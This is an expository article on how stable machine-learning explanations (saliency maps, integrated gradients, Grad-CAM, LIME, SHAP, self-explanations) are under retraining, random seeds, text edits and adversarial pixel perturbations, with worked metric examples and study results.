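# Stability of model explanations under paraphrase, perturbation and adversarial manipulation

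## What an explanation is and what it means for one to be stable

Modern machine learning models turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output using thousands to billions of numerical parameters. Nobody can read the reason for a particular output directly from those parameters, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations. Many explanations are feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by its influence on the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. A language model can also produce a self-explanation, which is its own statement, in words or as a ranked list, of why it gave an answer. An explanation is stable if it changes little under a change that should not matter.

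Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered a photograph that an image classifier had correctly labelled "trailer truck". They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The classifier gave the same label, but the saliency map now centred on a cloud above the truck. The researchers had chosen the cloud as their target beforehand, and they could move the map there with all three attribution methods they tried.

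A perturbation is a small change to an input, either random or chosen for its effect. A manipulation is a deliberate change that alters the explanation but leaves the predictions of interest the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) turned a saliency map into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the classifier's scores for all its categories stayed almost constant. The effect also occurs in newer networks. *eXIAA* (2025) reports an attack that worked better on a vision transformer than on ResNet-18, an older image classifier. The average shift in the model's confidence was mostly below 5%.

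Explanation methods differ in what their heat maps are supposed to measure, so whether anything went wrong in the truck example depends on the method.

### What each kind of explanation measures

The simplest feature attribution is the input gradient. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the output in question and $x_i$ one feature of the input. The gradient $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score would change if $x_i$ changed by a tiny amount and everything else stayed fixed. Software computes it by working backwards through the network's layers, which requires access to the model's internals. The gradient can miss a feature that contributes to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a model with a single feature, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2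 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire score.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way. Let $z_t$ be the point reached after a fraction $t$ of the journey, and $\partial_i f(z_t)$ the gradient for feature $i$ at that point. The feature's score is then

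$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_t)\, dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the path has length 2, so the feature's score is 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method divides the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline among the features. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and in practice it takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

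Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, shows which regions of an image count in favour of a given label. It applies to convolutional networks, whose filters each produce a small grid $A^k$ recording where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes these grids from the last convolutional layer and forms

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

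where $\alpha^c_k$ is the gradient of the score for label $c$ with respect to grid $k$, averaged over the grid, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the VGG network the resulting map has only 14 by 14 cells. Stretched over the photograph, it can pick out a cat but not the cat's stripes.

LIME needs no access to the internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier by querying the model on altered inputs. For a text, LIME deletes random selections of words; for an image, it greys out random patches. It records the model's score for each variant, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results by minimising

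$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ in reproducing $f$, weighted by the closeness measure $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the attribution. They describe how the model behaves near this one input, and what counts as near depends partly on how LIME samples and weights points.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides up the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, feature $i$ out of $d$ receives

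$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the score changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging over all possible orders. Take the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with 0 standing for an absent feature. Revealing $x_1$ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is one half. With 16 features, the exact calculation covers 32,768 sets of the other features for each feature, so general-purpose versions such as Kernel SHAP query the model on only a sample of sets. Some faster versions for particular model types use the model's internals instead.

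Most models need a value for every feature, so SHAP commonly replaces an absent feature with values from other records, called background data. This can produce a loan applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the same job. The model still scores such off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it receives in use, and SHAP uses those scores to compute the explanation. LIME has the same problem when it removes words from a text.

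A counterfactual explanation takes a different form. It names a change to the input that would have led to another output, for instance a higher income that would have secured the loan. The usual procedure looks for the input $x'$ nearest to $x$ at which the model gives the wanted result $y'$:

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The search for a counterfactual explanation queries the model on altered inputs and can also use gradients where available. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) connects these explanations to European data protection law and considers how they could help people understand a decision, contest it and obtain a different one in future.

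A self-explanation is a model's own account of its answer, given when the user asks for one. It may be a justification written after the answer or a chain of reasoning written before it. No formula links this text to the computation that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) reports the argument that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

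### Stability is relative to a change and a measure

An explanation method $E$ is stable if the explanations it gives before and after a change of type $T$ differ little according to a measure $D$. A claim of stability is incomplete unless it specifies $T$, $D$, and whether the difference is small on average or in the worst case.

Published definitions of stability differ. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, collect several. One measures how similar the explanations are for similar inputs. Another considers only minor variations in unimportant features, which requires knowing in advance which features are unimportant. Conti and colleagues keep the input fixed, run a method 50 times and determine how far down the ranking the order of features is reliable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) averages over small random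 noise in the input. Its example of perfect stability is the gradient of a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, which equals $w$ at every input. Ghorbani and colleagues instead search for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit, and a method that is stable under average noise may still fail that test.

Whether an explanation counts as stable depends just as much on the measure used to compare explanations. Suppose three features score 0.31, 0.30 and 0.02 in one explanation and 0.30, 0.31 and 0.02 in the next. The scores are almost identical, but a customer who is told only the most important reason for a refusal would get a different reason.

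Deciding that a change "should not matter" also takes judgement, because two inputs can look alike to a person while the model processes them differently. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal and co-authors criticised an early stability measure for assuming that a model behaves similarly on inputs that lie close together. They proposed also comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal representations or in its raw output scores.

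### Four things that can change

Four things can change between one explanation and the next: the input, the wording of the request, the model, and the explanation method's randomness or settings. Studies of stability often vary one of these and draw conclusions about explanations in general, so it helps to distinguish them.

In the truck example, the input changed while the classifier and the attribution method stayed the same. None of the three methods involves chance, so running any of them again on the original photograph would have returned the same map. The altered pixels must therefore have caused the map's jump to the cloud.

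Language models raise the separate issue of how a request is worded, because the user supplies both material (a film review, say) and an instruction about what to do with it. The model receives both as text, so the experimenter has to decide which part counts as input and which as request. A paraphrase rewords either part and keeps its meaning. Unlike in the truck example, this can change the answer itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that language models react to spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, and that removing a comma can alter the output. If the answer has changed, a changed explanation may be appropriate.

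The model may change because someone has tampered with it or because someone has trained it again. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares the explanations of such equivalent language models on 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differ by a single word. Agreement was close to perfect, and slightly lower when the researchers shuffled the words of the sentences, but the task was about as easy as one could set. Some attribution methods can even give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for DeepLIFT, one of the methods in the truck experiment.

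Lastly, the explanation can change even when the input, request and model stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, whose loan application a credit model rejects. The first run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. A second run, with the same model and application, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The runs differ only in their random sampling. For text, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) ranked words with Kernel SHAP under different random seeds. With 25 to 200 samples, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

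This variation, which remains when only random seeds or sampling change, is the noise floor. Self-explanations have one too, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. An experimenter who rewords a prompt and gets a different explanation has learned little about the effect of the rewording until they know how much the explanation varies when the prompt stays the same.

Drawing more samples reduces the noise in a method's explanations, but no amount of computation will remove a disagreement between settings that define different quantities to estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) demonstrates this with the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) attributes 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second now differs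 from the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines. SHAP's background data plays a similar role, so two differently composed backgrounds can define different quantities as well as give noisy estimates of the same one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was implausible but probably faithful. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The classifier probably did rely on such words, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples,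 and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous, because a fluent and sensible self-explanation may leave out whatever decided the answer, and its reader has no reason to look further.

A map that highlights the truck is more plausible than one that highlights the cloud. Whether the maps are faithful is harder to settle, because it depends on what a reader takes them to show. Ghorbani and colleagues maintain that the gradient maps correctly show the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the sensitivity itself differs sharply between them. Someone who reads the map as the reason for the label "trailer truck" will find it odd that the reason should move to the sky.

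For most models, there is no independent record of the true reasons for an output to check an explanation against. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the data. Stability is attractive because measuring it only requires comparing explanations with one another.

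There is an argument that a stable explanation is also more likely to be faithful. It assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption beneath many tests of faithfulness in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues restate it. If it holds, the classifier must have used nearly the same reasoning on the two truck photographs, because they are nearly identical and received the same label. Faithful explanations of that reasoning should also be nearly the same, so if one points to the truck and the other to the cloud, at least one must be unfaithful. The argument doesn't need the assumption about similar inputs in Alice's case, because there was only one model, one application and one computation to explain.

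## Repeated measurements without an adversary

Comparing Alice's two SHAP explanations is an example of the simplest kind of stability study. An experimenter computes an explanation, computes it again after an ordinary change or no change, and measures how much the two differ. The change might be typing errors in a text, random noise in an image or retraining the model. The experimenter doesn't pick changes for the damage they will do, so the results describe what users can expect in routine use.

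### Comparing two explanations

Suppose a method scores five features of a loan application as (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), and a second run gives (0.30, 0.40, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05). The top two features have swapped places, and so have the third and fourth.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders and ignores the sizes of the scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ features and no ties, then

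$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Here four features have each moved one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

Top-$k$ overlap considers only the $k$ features with the highest scores. Writing $T_k(E)$ for that set in explanation $E$,

$$S_k(E, E') = \frac{|T_k(E) \cap T_k(E')|}{k}$$

In the example, the top-1 overlap is 0 because the two runs rank different features first, but the top-2 overlap is 1 because they share the same top two features.

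For saliency maps, researchers often use intersection over union. They first fix a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. If $M$ and $M'$ are the two sets of highlighted pixels, the measure is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap M'|}{|M \cup M'|}$$

The same formula works for sets of words, where it is usually called Jaccard similarity. We can apply it to the example by treating the five features as pixels and rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.2, each map highlights three pixels and they share two, which gives 2/4. With a threshold of 0.5, both maps highlight only the same two pixels, which gives 1.

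Finally, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, here $\sqrt{0.025} \approx 0.16$. It depends on the units, so if the method had given its scores as percentages, the distance would be about 16. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that stability measures built on such distances are hard to compare across explanation methods, because the methods produce scores of different magnitudes.

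| Measure | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | The orders mostly agree |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | The main reason has changed |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | The two main reasons are the same |
| Intersection over union, threshold 0.2 | 0.5 | Half of the highlighted area is shared |
| Intersection over union, threshold 0.5 | 1 | The highlighted areas coincide |
| Euclidean distance | 0.16 | Depends on the scale of the scores |

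As in the earlier three-feature example, a customer who is told only the main reason for a refusal would get a different one. But a bank that lists two reasons in no particular order could call the explanation perfectly stable. The choice of measure should therefore depend on what the reader of the explanation sees. Self-explanations in prose need their own measures, because two sentences can share few words and still give the same reason.

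### Allowing for the size of the change

None of these measures takes into account how much the input changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio found nearby:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

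Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains the inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. For the two explanations in the example, the ratio would be 1.6 if their inputs were 0.1 apart and 16 if they were 0.01 apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods and don't say what value is good enough. Small steps make little sense for categorical data, so there they take the maximum over real records from the test set.

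Their two illustrations for tabular data rank SHAP and LIME in opposite orders. For a record from the Boston housing data, the estimate was 7.0 for SHAP and 18.2 for LIME. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records, the version of the measure that uses real records gave a maximum of 3.6 for SHAP and 0.7 for LIME. The dataset, the model and the version of the measure all differ between the two illustrations, so nobody can tell which difference caused the reversal.

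Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, left out the division. Their maximum sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as standard, is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert$$

The Lipschitz estimate can be infinite because in many networks the gradient jumps between neighbouring points, and dividing a jump by a vanishing distance gives an infinite ratio. Maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do. When the Lipschitz estimate is also finite, maximum sensitivity is at most $r$ times that estimate. Some evaluations average over the nearby inputs instead, but *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends looking at the maximum as well, because an acceptable average can hide a single large deviation. Neither the maximum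 nor the average measures accuracy, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would achieve a perfect zero.

The objection to input distance from the previous section, that a model may process two similar inputs differently, led Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, to a set of relative measures. The version for internal representations is

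$$\mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of the input inside the network, the inner divisions go element by element, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Only inputs $x'$ with the same predicted label count. The input version puts $x$ in place of $h(x)$, and the output version uses the change in the model's raw scores. If an explanation moves a lot while the network's internal state also moves a lot, the measure treats the movement as partly justified.

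Percentage changes remove the problem of units but give too much weight to small scores. In the worked example, the leading feature's fall from 0.40 to 0.30 counts as 25%, while the fourth feature's rise from 0.10 to 0.15 counts as 50%. A feature with a score near zero, which no reader would notice, can dominate the result.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods and a random control, using 100 test records from each of three datasets and 50 slightly altered copies of each record. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method on the representation and output measures. Yeh and colleagues also found that this averaging usually helps. It roughly halved the maximum sensitivity of gradient-based maps, from 0.56 to 0.28 for handwritten digits and from 1.16 to 0.59 for ImageNet photographs, but made no difference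 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

### The noise floor

With sampling methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, any comparison between two inputs includes the noise floor, and dividing by a small distance magnifies it. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05, comparing explanations for inputs 0.01 apart will produce a Lipschitz ratio of about 5 even if the method doesn't respond to the change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods which query the model on altered inputs are less robust than gradient-based ones, but sampling noise may account for part of that gap, because their formula doesn't separate noise from a response to the change in input.

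To estimate the noise floor, an experimenter runs the method many times on the same model and input, varying only the random seed, and computes the difference between every pair of runs. The 95th percentile of these differences is a useful threshold, since the difference between two runs exceeds it only one time in twenty when only the seed has changed.

With squared Euclidean distances, the experimenter can subtract the floor. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average explanation over many runs and $F(x)$ the average squared distance between two runs at $x$. If the runs are independent, then

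$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu(x') - \mu(x)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(x) + F(x')\big)$$

Suppose each of the five scores in the worked example has a standard deviation of 0.03 from run to run. The floor is then $2 \times 5 \times 0.03^2 = 0.009$. If the average squared distance between the two conditions is 0.025, the part due to the real change is 0.016, which corresponds to a distance of 0.13 instead of the uncorrected 0.16. The calculation needs averages over many runs because the distance between one pair of runs is noisy.

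Rank correlations and overlaps don't add up in this way, so they need a statistical test. One option is to pool the runs from before and after the change, randomly reassign the labels "before" and "after" several thousand times, and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed difference. Fixing the random seed is no substitute, because it makes repeated runs identical but the explanation the user receives is still only one of many possible draws.

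To decide how far down a ranking is reliable, Conti and colleagues estimate the distribution of each feature's scores over their 50 runs. They then measure how far the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features are separated:

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(s), q(s))\, ds}{\int \max(p(s), q(s))\, ds}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ features reaches a chosen separation, which was 0.9 in the experiments. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this requires average scores about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the first explanation of the worked example, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.03, the gaps of 0.10 and 0.15 between the leading scores are wide enough, but the gap of 0.05 between the third and fourth is too small, so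 $k$ is 3. This doesn't guarantee that the third feature belongs in the top three, since it may still swap places with the fourth.

In tests on random forest models, SHAP's scores hardly varied on two of four datasets. SHAP was at least as $k$-stable as LIME for 74% of heart disease records, and LIME was at least as $k$-stable as SHAP for 36%, with ties counted in both figures. DiCE, which derives scores from counterfactual explanations, did little better than random scores on a dataset of mobile phone prices. These results hold only for particular sample sizes.

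An accurate method can still have a low $k$. In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$, the two features have equal shares, so a sampling method that estimates them accurately will rank them differently from run to run. Conti and colleagues also point out that a method can reach the maximum $k$ by returning the same arbitrary but distinct scores on every run.

### Ordinary edits to a text

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how word-level explanations change under the kind of noise users introduce. They took 200 texts from each of three collections: news items, complete film reviews, and sentences from film reviews. They edited every text in six ways: swapping characters, deleting characters, deleting words, reordering words, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. They applied each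 edit at three levels of severity and tested six language models, which gave 64,800 cases.

The researchers explained each prediction by removing one word at a time and recording how far the probability of the predicted label fell. This procedure involves no sampling, and they also turned off random sampling in the models, so the noise floor should be close to zero. Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of cases in which the edit changed which word ranked as most important. The flip rate averaged 0.47 for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models with 110 and 125 million parameters. For four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.15 down to 0.08.

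Label changes don't explain these flips. When Zhang and colleagues counted only cases in which the label stayed the same, the flip rate fell from 0.475 to 0.471 for BERT and from 0.083 to 0.075 for the largest Llama model. The type of edit mattered far more. Deleting words produced a flip rate of 0.83 in the older models and 0.20 in the newer ones, while synonyms and translation, which preserve the meaning, produced a rate of at most 0.03 in both groups. Some flips after deletion must be correct, because the edit sometimes removes the most important word.

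The flip rate also exaggerates how much an explanation changes. For BERT, the Jaccard similarity between the five most important words before and after the edit averaged 0.62. Two lists that share three of their five words score 0.43, and lists that share four score 0.67, so a typical edit left most of the top five words unchanged.

The comparison between older and newer models is harder to interpret. The two groups differ in both architecture and size, the latter by a factor of more than 50, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate their effects. RoBERTa's results are also peculiar, because the share of its labels that changed was zero to three decimal places on all three collections, even though the most severe edits deleted a fifth of the words. RoBERTa may be extremely robust, but a classifier that barely responded to the text would produce the same figure. All the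 words would then have nearly equal scores, and a negligible change could alter which one ranked highest.

### Training the same model again

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) kept the texts the same and varied only the random seed used in training. They trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell opinion articles from news, with identical training data and settings. The seed determined the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the articles, and which neurons the software temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the researchers selected subsets of 100 models whose accuracy didn't differ significantly.

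The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. The method is deterministic, so all the variation came from the models. The correlation between explanations from the 100 most accurate models was 0.15 for one short news text that the models classified alike and 0.42 for another. On a text about a parliamentary motion, two of the models gave the most weight to punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised words such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A simple statistical model based on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, because its training always converges on the same solution, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

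Comparing 100 models pairwise takes 4,950 comparisons, so the group later correlated each explanation with the average of the others instead. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) compared this correlation with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variation between words in the average explanation by the variation of each word's score across models. They constructed examples in which the correlation detects that models disagree completely about which words matter most, but the ratio doesn't. Unlike the ratio, the correlation doesn't change when the same amount is added to all the scores in an explanation.

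Explanations correlate more strongly with their average than with each other, because averaging cancels out noise. If all explanations share a common pattern plus independent noise of equal size, a correlation of $r$ between pairs corresponds to roughly $\sqrt{r}$ with the average, so 0.15 becomes 0.39. This matters when reading *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, which reports values of about 0.7 for one of its artificial tasks. In that task, every text in one class contained the name "John", and texts in the other class had a random word instead. Agreement was lower for the texts without the name. The model could recognise these texts only by the absence of "John", which an attribution over the words in the text cannot show.

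Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks. In each pool, only one source of randomness varied: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the switched-off neurons. They then compared the explanations from pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest top-$k$ overlap. On images, the sources differed less. Having more equally accurate networks didn't necessarily mean that their explanations agreed less.

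The data used for evaluation can add to the instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained from different seeds. When each model also had its own test set, the order of importance was unstable for 37% of feature pairs. With the same training method but one fixed test set, the figure was 23%.

Coarser explanations are often more stable under retraining. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan vehicle routes, explanations from four training seeds agreed on the most important location only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 81% to 99% of the time for most networks, but only about 63% of the time for some.

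Unlike Alice's two explanations, these describe different models, which may have learned to rely on different words. If so, both explanations can be faithful, and a method that gave the same explanation for both models would be wrong about at least one. Low agreement across seeds is still a good reason not to present one model's explanation as an account of how news differs from opinion.

### Before and after fine-tuning

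Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, examined what happens to saliency maps when a network is trained further. They took three image networks and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five categories, first training only the final classification layer and then fine-tuning all the layers. They compared maps from the two stages for 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times.

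The maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights every cell of the network's internal grids by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each grid a single weight calculated from higher-order derivatives. The table compares the maps before and after fine-tuning by intersection over union (IoU) and by the correlation between pixel values.

| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | Grad-CAM++, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
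|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

By intersection over union, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability is valid only for a particular combination of network and explanation method. Their results suggest that it also depends on the measure of stability. Under LayerCAM, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses the ranking by intersection over union. Under both explanation methods, ResNet50V2 ranks last by intersection over union and first by correlation.

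The reversal between InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 is less clear than it appears from the averages. These give rare conditions extra weight, so tuberculosis carries 53% of the weight with only 4% of the test images. In the paper's image-by-image comparison, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019. When conditions are considered separately, the order of the two networks reverses only for pneumonia. The size of the gaps is stronger evidence for the paper's thesis. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's stays at about 0.82.

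The noise floor for this comparison would be the difference between networks trained the same way with different seeds. The paper's significance tests treat the images as the sample, so they can't show whether another training run would produce the same ranking. The networks themselves also changed between the two stages. InceptionV3's F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.767 to 0.965. A map that changed after such an improvement may accurately reflect that the network now uses different parts of the X-ray.

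### Random changes and the worst case

Studies of ordinary variation sample typical changes, which can be a poor guide to the worst ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose an explanation is sensitive to changes in only one direction in the space of such images. A random perturbation spreads over all directions, and its component in the sensitive direction is typically about 1/388 of its length (388 is the square root of 150,528). A perturbation of the same size aimed in that direction would move the explanation hundreds of times as far. Real explanations are sensitive to more than one direction, which narrows the gap, but the largest change found in a random sample is still only a lower bound on the true maximum.

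This also applies to maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues estimate by random sampling, and it is why Ghorbani and colleagues use random noise only as a baseline for their targeted perturbations. For some of their results, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used optimisation instead of random sampling to search for the most damaging nearby input. For a photograph of a dog, they found a version that looks almost the same to a person. The classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the saliency map changed markedly.

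## Experiments that alter the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's dog photograph came from a deliberate search, and many later experiments use the same design. The experimenter looks for a small change to the input that alters the explanation as much as possible, or moves it towards a chosen target, while the model's output stays the same. Researchers call such a search an adversarial attack, even when no one has hostile intentions.

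### What the search optimises

With $E(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$, the usual form of the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(E(x),\, E(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $D$ measures how far the two explanations differ, for instance by counting how many of the top 1,000 pixels drop out. The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is its limit, which was 8 for the truck photograph. The last condition requires the label to stay the same, but the model's confidence could still fall from 99% to 51%. Stricter studies also keep the output scores nearly constant. An attacker who wants a particular explanation $E^t$ minimises $D(E(x+\delta), E^t)$ instead.

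If an adversarial search succeeds even once, it proves that some input within the allowed perturbation limit disrupts the explanation. We can't infer from this how often such inputs occur without an adversary, because the search picks its result from an enormous number of candidates. A failed search is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might succeed.

### Moving a saliency map

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced this kind of attack, and the truck photograph is one of their results. In each round, their procedure computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase $D$, moves every value by 0.5 in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After 300 rounds, it returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept the original label.

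They used three versions of $D$. The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The centre-of-mass attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible across the image. The targeted attack concentrates the scores in a chosen region, such as the cloud above the truck.

The researchers tested the top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. Both attacks disturbed the maps far more than random noise did. But even randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Those 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph, and the overall shape of the maps hardly changed under noise, so the overlap can be low even when a viewer would see much the same map. How far the map's centre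 moved matched visible changes better, and the centre-of-mass attack produced the most noticeable ones.

Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods to the attacks. Explanations were also more robust for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 than for those in ImageNet. The results for the targeted attack are only individual examples, because someone has to choose a region for each image.

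Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. They trained the last layer of a network to tell roses from sunflowers, then altered 200 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label increased.

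Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder task, which was to reproduce an arbitrary map over the whole image. They minimised

$$\lVert E(x+\delta) - E^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives the scores for all categories and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search protects them. The formula doesn't limit the size of $\delta$, so they checked afterwards, by three measures and by eye, that the images still looked alike.

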